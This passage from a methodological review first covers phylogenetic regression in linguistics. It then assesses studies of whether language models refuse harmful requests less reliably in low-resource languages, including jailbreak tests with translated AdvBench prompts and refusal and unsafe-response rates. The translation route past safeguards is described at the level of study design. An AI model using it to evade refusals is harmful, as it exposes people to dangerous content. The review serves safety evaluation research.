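| Independent | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) |
| Hierarchical, between families | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) |
| Hierarchical, within families | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |
| Phylogenetic, between families | 0.73 (0.46 to 0.92) | 0.58 (0.34 to 0.78) |
| Phylogenetic, along branches | 0.35 (0.07 to 0.62) | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) |

Both claims look well supported if we treat the languages as independent. The hierarchical model is inconclusive about whether prefixes and prepositions are correlated within families, but the phylogenetic model indicates that they are. By contrast, the correlation between the number of speakers and the number of sounds exists only between families. Jäger concludes that this essentially rules out a direct causal link and that a third factor, probably connected with geography, explains the correlation.

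That conclusion is a little too strong. The interval does rule out all but a weak correlation between the changes. But populations can grow or collapse within a few generations, so today's number of speakers may be a poor guide to the number when the sounds changed. The models also leave out contact between languages, as Jäger acknowledges.

Family labels accounted for most of the improvement in fit. On a logarithmic scale of how well each model predicts the data, the hierarchical model scored about 170 points higher than the independent one for the first claim and 620 higher for the second. Adding the tree raised the scores by another 27 and 133 points, which are still decisive margins.

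Jäger uses the *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process* instead of Brownian motion. The chapter describes it as a "random walk on a leash", because the trait moves at random but a constant pull draws it back towards an average value. The correlation between two languages is e^(−α*t*), where *t* is the length of the path between them on the tree and α is the strength of the pull. (Jäger writes α as λ, but it isn't Pagel's λ.) At a path length of five units, the estimates imply a correlation of about 0.77 for the position of words like "in" and about a third for the number of speakers. How well the same tree predicts similarity between languages can therefore vary by trait, and nobody can assume that it predicts similarity in safety results well or poorly.

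The chapter also argues that regression is unsuitable for this kind of data because it takes the predictor as given and models only the outcome. Safety researchers can still use regression to ask whether resource level helps predict unsafe answers, if they estimate separate slopes within and between language families.

### A tree of 3,399 languages

Historical linguists' family trees usually have no branch lengths, and they stop at the boundaries of accepted families. Jäger therefore built a tree of 3,399 languages from lists of words for 105 basic concepts. A program aligned the words for each concept across languages, converted the alignments to yes-or-no features and searched for the tree that best explained those features.

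The tree partly matches Glottolog's expert classification. Of the 84 Glottolog families with at least four languages in the tree, 59 (70%) form a *clade*, a branch that contains all of the family's languages and no others. In the version of the tree for the 422 languages, the Uralic and Turkic languages form clades, but Greek appears as the closest relative of Germanic, and Armenian falls outside the rest of Indo-European. The Afro-Asiatic languages split into seven groups and the Atlantic-Congo languages into five.

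Those last errors matter for safety research because they make the tree weakest for several of the low-resource languages that researchers test most often. Amharic and Hausa are Afro-Asiatic, while Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu are Atlantic-Congo. Jäger adds the family term to the phylogenetic model because the tree may be unreliable above the family level. The tree's branch lengths measure vocabulary change, which is only loosely related to elapsed time.

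Researchers can use a second tree to check whether results depend on such errors. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (Wientzek, 2026) builds one by training a small neural network on word lists for the same 3,399 languages. Each run takes minutes on a laptop, whereas Jäger's tree took days on a computing cluster, and the new tree is somewhat closer to Glottolog's classification on a standard measure. Both trees depend on similarities between words, so they could share some errors, particularly where languages have borrowed basic vocabulary.

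### Future tense and saving

The economist Keith Chen reported in 2013 that people save less if their language requires a special form for the future, as English does with "it will rain". In *Future Tense and Economic Decisions*, Roberts, Winters and Chen (2015) tested whether this correlation resulted from shared history. The original data came from a survey with more than 140,000 usable answers from people in many countries.

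They applied nine tests, and by their summary the correlation passed six. It was stronger than the correlations between saving and 190 of 192 other linguistic features, and it had the expected direction in 99% of random samples with one language per family. It did not hold in the main mixed-effects model, in phylogenetic regressions within single families or in a test that shuffled the data only within families. The paper reports the result of that last test inconsistently. In the summary, shuffled data gave a stronger correlation 5.5% of the time, just missing significance, but the detailed results give *p*-values below 0.03.

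The phylogenetic regression used one value for each of 95 languages, after adjusting for income, age and other characteristics. Its result depended on how the researchers translated the tree into correlations:

| Assumption | Effect of future marking on saving | *p* | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagel's λ | −0.91 | 0.03 | −175.9 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck | −1.33 | 0.001 | −185.5 |
| Brownian motion | 0.37 | 0.38 | −209.2 |

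The Brownian motion model reversed the direction of the effect, but it also fitted the data worst, with the lowest log-likelihood. The best-fitting model supported Chen's claim. If the researchers had reported results under only one of these assumptions, readers wouldn't have known how much the answer depended on that choice.

The mixed-effects model kept the individual answers and included random effects for country, language family and region. This time, the effect was that of speaking a language *without* required future marking. With newer survey data added and one slope for everyone, the estimate was 0.20, with a standard error of 0.05 (*p* = 0.0002). When the slope could vary between countries, families and regions, the estimate was similar, at 0.26, but its standard error rose to 0.16 (*p* = 0.28), so there was no longer clear evidence that the effect applied generally.

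Roberts and colleagues have good reasons to consider the mixed-effects model with varying slopes the best test. It uses people's own answers and accounts for both ancestry and geography. The phylogenetic regression had to join all families at a single root, which they placed 60,000 years ago without claiming the date was realistic. But the tree probably isn't the main reason the two tests disagree, because the mixed-effects model with a single slope agreed with the phylogenetic regression. Safety researchers face the same choice between a single slope and varying slopes whenever the effect of scarce text differs between AI models or language families.

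No version of these tests could show whether grammar changes behaviour. The paper recommended experiments, and in *Language and economic behaviour*, Robertson, Roberts and colleagues (2025) later measured how much speakers use the future tense. They report that using it makes people discount future rewards less, the opposite of what Chen's explanation requires.

### A test of 191 grammatical universals

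*Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses* (Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent application. It used data from Grambank to test 191 proposed universals, which are rules such as "if a language puts the verb last, it puts words like 'in' after the noun". A typical test used about 1,650 languages.

When they treated languages as independent, 174 of the 191 rules (91%) had support, meaning that the 95% interval for the relationship excluded zero. They then added terms for the family tree, geographic distance and large regions of the world, and repeated each analysis on 100 plausible trees. Support fell to 89 rules (47%). (The paper's counts by type add up to only 85, but the discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.)

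A further analysis tested whether the two features in each supported rule tend to change together along the branches of the tree. Sixty of the original 191 rules (31%) passed both tests. These included 24 of the 30 rules about hierarchies, such as the rule that a language with a special form for two of something also has a plural, but only 8 of the 72 rules that link word order to other parts of grammar.

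Verkerk and colleagues describe many of the failed rules as artifacts of non-independence. For an individual rule, however, an interval that includes zero may only mean that the evidence is too weak. The overall drop and the number of surviving rules are more convincing. If none of the 191 relationships were real, about ten would pass the first corrected test by chance, but 89 did.

They also replaced the tree with simple family labels, using only families with at least five languages. Of the 89 rules, 67 still had support, and the estimated effects from the two methods correlated at 0.93. As in Jäger's case studies, family labels provided much of the correction. A safety study with no suitable tree can therefore still make a useful correction if it includes enough families.

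### Borrowing, deep history and single events

A family tree can be a poor guide to which languages are most alike today. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026), a study of how language models apply what they learn in one language to others, gives the example of Norwegian. Norwegian and Icelandic descend from Old West Norse, while Danish descends from Old East Norse. But Norwegian has lost the case system that Icelandic kept, and Norwegians can read Danish much more easily than Icelandic. The tree would pair Norwegian with Icelandic, but a language model that learns from modern text would probably treat it more like Danish. Adding a geographic term to the regression helps only partly, because it assigns the same similarity to every pair of languages that are the same distance apart.

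Nobody knows how the major families are related, if they are related at all. *Phylogenetic typology* (Jäger and Wahle, 2021) therefore gives each family its own tree, covering 1,626 languages in 175 lineages. Languages without known relatives become trees with a single branch. This avoids guessing about the distant past, but it assumes that families are independent, which can be false if they have been in contact. Repeating the analysis on many trees, as Verkerk and colleagues did, shows how sensitive the result is to uncertainty about the tree, but it can't reveal an error that all the trees share.

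A single historical event can also produce a significant result. Suppose 20 languages provide 19 independent comparisons. In 18 of them, the differences in text and safety are of typical size and unrelated. In the other, which compares two branches of the tree, both differences are four times as large, and the branch with more text is safer. That comparison alone makes the slope significant (*p* ≈ 0.04), and without it the slope would be zero.

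Brownian motion makes such a large jump very unlikely, so the regression treats it as strong evidence. But jumps are common in AI development, where a developer might add both text and refusal examples for all the major Romance languages in a single update. Refitting the regression without each branch in turn would show whether the result depends on one of them. Roberts and colleagues similarly removed all Indo-European and Afro-Asiatic languages, more than half of their sample. The effect stayed about the same (−0.94), but *p* rose from 0.03 to 0.06. The correlation therefore did not come only from those two families, although the remaining evidence was weaker.

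### Refusals did not evolve along a tree

Phylogenetic regression can in principle be used for safety, even though languages don't inherit safety behaviour and refusals didn't evolve by Brownian motion along a tree. As before, it matters only which languages have similar errors, not why. Jäger takes the same view even of grammar, treating the tree as a stand-in for the similarities to expect between languages rather than a faithful account of their past. Only data can show whether the tree also predicts which languages have similar safety errors.

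The indirect evidence supports using the tree only for close relatives. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) examined how a translation model, NLLB-200, represents the same concepts in 135 languages. Within subfamilies, languages with more similar basic vocabulary also had more similar representations, with a rank correlation of 0.67 after controlling for script. The correlation was 0.10 between different branches of Indo-European and 0.04 between unrelated families. If safety results followed this pattern, the deep branches of the tree would hardly matter, and the best table of correlations would have high values for pairs like Spanish and Portuguese and near-zero values for almost all other pairs.

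The pattern may also differ between models. *Similarity All The Way Up* finds that models explicitly trained to be multilingual match a tree of word similarity more closely than other models. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) finds that the internal features behind refusals work similarly across languages in some model designs but depend more on the language in others. Researchers should therefore estimate λ separately for each model instead of assuming a common value.

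### Replacing the tree with script, tokens or training data

If ancestry isn't what makes the results similar, researchers can keep the same equation but use a table of correlations based on something closer to the actual cause.

| Possible cause | Similarity between two languages |
|---|---|
| Ancestry | Shared branch length |
| Contact | Closeness on a map, or the share of borrowed words |
| Script | 1 if they use the same script, 0 if not |
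| Tokenization | Share of tokens that appear in both |
| Training data | Share of text from the same sources, such as translated laws |

This is a good reply to the objection about inheritance, and some of these tables may well work better than a tree for AI models, but they also have problems that a tree doesn't.

Some tables of similarities are mathematically impossible. Suppose a researcher judges that errors in Maltese have a correlation of 0.9 with those in Arabic and 0.9 with those in Italian, while errors in Arabic and Italian have a correlation of zero. Each judgement seems reasonable by itself, but together they imply that the Arabic error minus the Maltese error plus the Italian error has a variance of 3 − 1.8 − 1.8, or −0.6, times σ², and a variance can't be negative. Correlations from a tree never have this problem. Researchers who build a table another way have to check for it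 and may have to adjust the values.

Some of the tables also depend on the amount of training text. Languages with little training text, for example, may share many small tokens for that reason alone. If the regression treats languages with similar tokens as relatives, it will give less weight to comparisons between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages, which provide much of the evidence about the effect of scarce text. Tables based on script or ancestry avoid this problem.

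A regression can include several tables at once, but they overlap. In the data on saving, distance on the tree and distance on the map had a rank correlation of 0.38, and many neighbouring languages also share a script. With a few dozen languages, a researcher can seldom tell how much of the similarity comes from each cause. The slope for resource level may still be stable, and if it stays about the same with every plausible table, the researcher doesn't need to know which table is right.

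As of December 2026, no phylogenetic regression of refusal rates or unsafe-response rates appears to have been published. Neuwinger and colleagues' results for 60 languages would be a reasonable place to start, because they report a rate for each language and each model. Researchers could fit the regression with no correlations, with family labels, with each of the two large trees, and with script, choosing all of these before looking at the slopes. They could then leave out one family at a time and compare how well each version predicts the missing rates. If no version with correlations predicted better than the one without, that would be some evidence that ordinary regression is adequate for those models. Most safety studies cover only about ten languages, which is too few even to estimate λ.

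## How well the evidence for a low-resource safety gap holds up

The best-known finding in cross-language safety research is that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little digital text. Researchers have reported it repeatedly since 2023, but they have tested different languages and counted different things as failures.

### The early findings

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tested GPT-4 in English and 12 other languages with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English collection. The unsafe-response rate in English was below 1%. The headline figure of 79% for low-resource languages is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of four such languages. The rates in the individual languages ranged from 16% to 53% and averaged 35%.

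The 79% describes the risk from someone who can try several languages. It would rise if the researchers added a fifth language, even one in which GPT-4 was fairly safe, so it doesn't measure how safe the model is in a typical low-resource language. The two groups did differ widely, since the same measure gave 11% for the high-resource group. The four low-resource languages come from four families, so relatedness is a minor problem. In two of them, about two thirds of the answers were neither harmful nor refusals, which is a bigger problem.

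Two studies from 2024 also supported a low-resource safety gap. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that one found harmful answers about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The other found that models also followed instructions less reliably in languages with fewer resources. Developers have since replaced the models tested in all three studies.

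### Five studies from 2026

More recent studies have very different designs. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals in 23 languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested and retrained models in 12 European languages (*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, 2026). Vij, Chua and colleagues reported tests that government AI safety institutes ran together in ten languages (*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). *SomaliBench Eval* compares Somali with English, and *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compares ten African languages with English.

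The counts below include English and follow the published language lists.

| Study | Languages | Families | Scripts | Unit of analysis | Check on prompts | Check on labels | Allowed for relatedness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aziz and colleagues | 23 | 8 | 14 | Language rates, averaged by tier | Software compared back-translations with the English | People rechecked 600 low-resource answers | No |
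| Krasnodębska and colleagues | 12 | 1 | 1 | Language rates, averaged by tier | People audited 1,200 examples | Two classifiers, with a third model for disagreements | No |
| Vij and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 6 | One rate per language and model | Native speakers | People labelled the answers | No |
| *SomaliBench Eval* | 2 | 2 | 1 | Pairs of prompts | Native-speaker author | The author rechecked 74 labels | Not applicable |
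| Azime and colleagues | 11 | 3 | 2 | Scores per model, averaged over languages | Native speakers | People rechecked samples in three languages | No |

### Twenty-three languages in eight families

Aziz and colleagues found a 44-point gap between the average refusal rates in high-resource and low-resource languages, and their results are more consistent than that average gap shows. In all three models, all six low-resource languages had lower refusal rates for harmful requests than any of the other 17 languages. If the languages were independent and resource level made no difference, such a complete separation would have a *p*-value of about 0.00002.

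The languages aren't independent, since eight of the ten high-resource ones are Indo-European. But three families in the sample include both low-resource and better-resourced languages, so it is possible to compare relatives. These are refusal rates for harmful requests, averaged over the three models:

| Group | Better-resourced | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-Aryan (a branch of Indo-European) | Hindi, 75% | Sinhala, 50% |
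| Semitic (a branch of Afro-Asiatic) | Arabic and Hebrew, 83% | Amharic, 29% |
| Sino-Tibetan | Chinese, 85% | Burmese, 42% |

The average gap is 41 points. A *t*-test on the three gaps gives *p* ≈ 0.04, but three are too few to check its assumptions. The comparison makes it unlikely that family differences alone produced the overall result.

Script may explain part of the gap, because the two sides of each comparison use different scripts and the low-resource languages use ones that are rare in training text. It can't explain all of it, since Swahili and Yoruba use the Latin alphabet and still had refusal rates of only 49% and 44%. Distance from English is harder to rule out because the sample has no low-resource language that closely resembles English, such as Faroese.

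Aziz and colleagues also tested harmless requests. Among the six low-resource languages, Qwen refused harmful requests most often in Yoruba (43.5%), but it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so it was hardly distinguishing between the two. In Amharic, it refused a slightly higher share of harmless requests (5.4%) than harmful ones (4.4%).

Errors by the AI judge probably don't explain the gap. In the human check of 600 low-resource answers, the judge's label differed from the human label on 45, and 32 of those were non-refusals that the judge had labeled as refusals. The true refusal rates in these languages are therefore probably a little lower than the published ones. The check did not cover high-resource languages, so it can't show how much correcting the judge's errors would change the gap.

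### A gap in refusals or in harmful answers?

The judge in that study labelled answers only as refusals or non-refusals, so nonsense and harmful answers fell into the same group. *SomaliBench Eval* separates the two, and three of its four models match or nearly match those that Aziz and colleagues used. It gave each model 100 harmful requests in both languages:

| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, Somali | Unclear, Somali |
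|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 7 | 0 | 12 | 81 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 71 |
| Aya 23 8B | 83 | 5 | 17 | 4 | 91 |

The refusal gaps range from 40 to 93 points, and paired tests give *p*-values below 10⁻¹¹ for all four models. But the unsafe-response rate rose only for Llama and Gemma. It stayed the same for Qwen and fell for Aya.

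Both increases are statistically significant (paired tests give *p* ≈ 0.0005 for Llama and 0.002 for Gemma), but rereading the answers weakens the Llama result. The author, a native speaker of Somali, reread all 30 Somali answers that counted as unsafe and found that only nine were coherent passages of Somali, all of them from Gemma.

As a control, the study included 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma gave helpful answers to 32% of them, and the other three models to 2% or fewer. The low refusal rates of those three models in Somali mostly show that they can barely hold a conversation in the language. The study therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that all four models refuse much less often in Somali than in English, and that one of them sometimes gives coherent harmful answers.

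One person translated the prompts and checked the labels, so a second Somali speaker might have judged some answers differently. Disagreements over a few labels could change the small unsafe-response rates but not refusal gaps of this size.

Aziz and colleagues did not test Somali, and their models may be better at Swahili or Khmer. Still, some of the 44-point gap in their averages probably comes from confused answers rather than harmful ones, though it is impossible to tell how much from their published rates.

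### Resource tiers that follow branches of a family

Krasnodębska and colleagues measured harmful answers directly. They had AI models write new harmful requests in each language rather than using translated test sets, and tested 1,400 per language. Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe responses to an average of 2.0% of requests in six high-resource languages and 18.5% in six low-resource ones. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the rates were 1.6% and 4.4%.

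All six languages in the first group are Germanic or Romance, and all six in the second are Slavic or Baltic. Resource tier is therefore completely confounded with language branch in this sample, and no analysis of the tier averages can separate their effects. The label "low-resource" is also applied loosely. Polish is in the second group but counts as high-resource in the study by Aziz and colleagues, and only Latvian falls below the 0.1% cut-off in the classification that Kanepajs and colleagues used for the official EU languages.

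Comparing the Slavic languages with one another is more informative. For the smaller Llama model, the unsafe-response rates were 2.3% in Polish, 13.0% in Czech, 12.2% in Slovak and 33.7% in Slovenian. The rates roughly increase as the amount of text in each language decreases, which supports the resource explanation because the four languages are closely related and share an alphabet. But the larger model had similar rates in Polish, Czech and Slovak (3.3%, 2.8% and 2.4%), and only Slovenian stood out, at 7.4%.

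Each language had its own prompts, so some sets might have been more provocative than others. The study allows a check on this because it also tested versions of both models without their usual refusal behaviour. These versions gave harmful answers about equally often in the two groups (59.8% and 59.0% for the smaller model, 67.2% and 68.7% for the larger). So the gap in the ordinary models seems to come from refusals, not from the prompts or an inability to answer. The check works only for the group averages, because the rates in individual languages varied widely, from 26% in German to 79% in Polish for the smaller model.

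The paper also concludes that safety training carries over better between related languages. The researchers started from the smaller model without refusals and trained it on refusals in one language at a time. For all 12 test languages, however, training in English or French worked best, apart from training in the test language itself. Training in English made the model safer in Portuguese than training in Spanish did, and safer in Polish than training in Czech did. Relatedness may still help after accounting for the general advantage of English and French. For example, after training in Slovak, the model was safest in Czech. But the researchers did only one training run per language, so small differences could be due to chance.

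### Slightly behind English

The joint government exercise, published in January 2026, found that safeguards in other languages "tend to lag slightly behind English". Institutes from Asia, Africa, Europe, Australia and Canada tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B with up to 699 prompts per language. They measured the *acceptability rate*, the share of answers that were both safe and relevant. It averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English.

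This is weaker evidence for a low-resource gap than it may seem, because Mandarin and Japanese, which are high-resource languages, also fell behind English. The exercise found a difference between English and other languages, which one would expect if developers did most of their safety training in English, however much text exists in the other languages.

English didn't always do best either. On privacy, its acceptability rate was about 8 points below that of the best other language for one model and 14 for the other. These differences are probably exaggerated, because the best of nine estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

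The measure also mixes safety with language ability. An irrelevant answer counts as unacceptable even if it is harmless, and the testers saw more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. They found no significant difference between Cantonese and English, but they used only about 150 Cantonese prompts, none of them from the category in which non-English safeguards did worst.

People labelled the answers in every language. This matters because the AI judge's labels differed from theirs on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, so the judge's errors could have been as large as the gap with English. But each institute labelled one to three languages, so if one team was stricter than another, its languages would look less safe. Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative and list the small number of annotators and the single test run per language among the limitations.

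### Ten African languages and newer models

Azime and colleagues tested much newer models. They built about 1,000 test prompts per language, half harmful and half harmless, around situations in particular African countries. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. An AI judge scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well it handled the safety risk and how good its language was.

| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
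|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 65.8 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

All ten models in the full comparison had lower safety scores in the African languages, but the gap ranged from 2 to 44 points. The models whose language quality fell more also tended to have larger safety gaps (a correlation of about 0.87).

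Part of that correlation comes from the scoring rules. The judge gave no safety credit to answers that were harmless only because they were incoherent, so a model that writes Wolof badly will usually get a low safety score in Wolof too. Azime and colleagues found many such answers and called them "incidental non-assistance". The rule is sensible for measuring whether a safeguard works, but because of it, a gap of 44 points doesn't imply that harmful answers were 44 points more common.

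The comparison also includes only one high-resource language, English, so any way in which English differs from the other ten, such as its share of safety training, could contribute to the gap. The ten vary greatly in how much text is available. One large web collection holds 2,400 megabytes of Swahili and 5 of Wolof. Seven of the ten belong to one family, so researchers could use the results for each language to test whether the amount of available text affects safety among related languages.

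### Agreement between studies that share their materials

So many studies have found a gap that it can look like a general law. But they often draw on the same materials:

| Shared material | Studies that used it |
|---|---|
| Requests from AdvBench | Yong and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues, *SomaliBench Eval* |
| Google Translate | Yong and colleagues, Aziz and colleagues, Azime and colleagues |
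| Llama 3.1 8B | Aziz and colleagues, Krasnodębska and colleagues, *SomaliBench Eval*, Azime and colleagues |
| Swahili | Aziz and colleagues, Vij and colleagues, Azime and colleagues |

*Minionese*, the 18-language benchmark discussed earlier, also used Google Translate and a small Llama model.

Studies that share materials can also share errors. As with JailbreakBench, developers may have trained their models to refuse AdvBench's English requests. *SomaliBench Eval* acknowledges that part of its gap could reflect this training, which almost certainly didn't include the Somali versions. If so, every study that translates AdvBench would overstate the gap.

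The design effect applies to studies as well as languages. If the errors of five equally precise studies have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average of the five is only as precise as the average of 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent studies. Nobody has estimated the actual correlation.

The low-resource languages overlap too. The studies of 23 languages, of Somali and of African languages together include 14 different low-resource languages. Eleven are African languages from just two families, Atlantic-Congo and Afro-Asiatic. The other three are Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala. None of the five studies from 2026 includes an Indigenous language of the Americas.

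Even so, none of the shared materials can account for all the results. Krasnodębska and colleagues and Azime and colleagues used new requests, so familiarity with AdvBench can't explain their gaps. A native speaker wrote the Somali prompts, and people labelled the answers in the government exercise. Each study would need a different alternative explanation, which is possible but becomes less plausible as the studies accumulate. Their agreement is good evidence that many small open models refuse less reliably in a range of low-resource languages.

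The evidence doesn't establish that every model has a low-resource safety gap. The gap was only 2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna in the African languages, and the unsafe-response rate of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b was at most 2% in each of the 12 European languages. In the item response study described earlier, about a third of the model configurations were least safe in English, and *TukaBench* found higher unsafe-response rates in English for some models.

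### Is scarce text the cause?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* names uneven training text and a lack of safety examples in these languages as two of the main causes of the gap. Most of the evidence that uneven training text contributes is correlational, though a few comparisons in the newer studies come closer to an experiment.

Azime and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 4B and a version of it adapted to African languages. In those languages, the adapted version scored 50.6 for safety and the original scored 36.0. The gap with English shrank from 42 points to 19, but about a third of that narrowing came from the English score falling from 78.0 to 70.0. Adaptation can also change how a model follows instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on ordinary text.

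Training on safety examples can also narrow the gap. When the researchers trained another small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on examples of suitable answers and refusals in English and African languages, its safety score rose from 50.3 to 68.7 in the African languages and from 78.4 to 84.4 in English.

Aziz and colleagues improved refusals without retraining the models. Their method uses a small classifier to detect harmful requests, then strengthens the models' internal signal for harmfulness. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, but only from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Some of the gap can be closed, then, without training on more text. This doesn't show what caused the gap, because too little text in the original training could have weakened the signal that the method strengthens.

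The European study had less consistent results. To restore refusals in the two Llama models, it trained them either on English examples alone or on examples in all 12 languages. In the Slavic and Baltic languages, the larger model's unsafe-response rate was 9.1% after English training and 0.8% after training in all 12. English training worked better for the smaller model, with a rate of 3.3%, compared with 6.0% after multilingual training. The multilingual set also had 12 times as many examples, so even the larger model's result could be due to the amount of safety training rather than the number of languages.

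These comparisons show that developers can reduce the gap in several ways. But none of the comparisons varied only the amount of ordinary text in a language, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from a shortage of that text.
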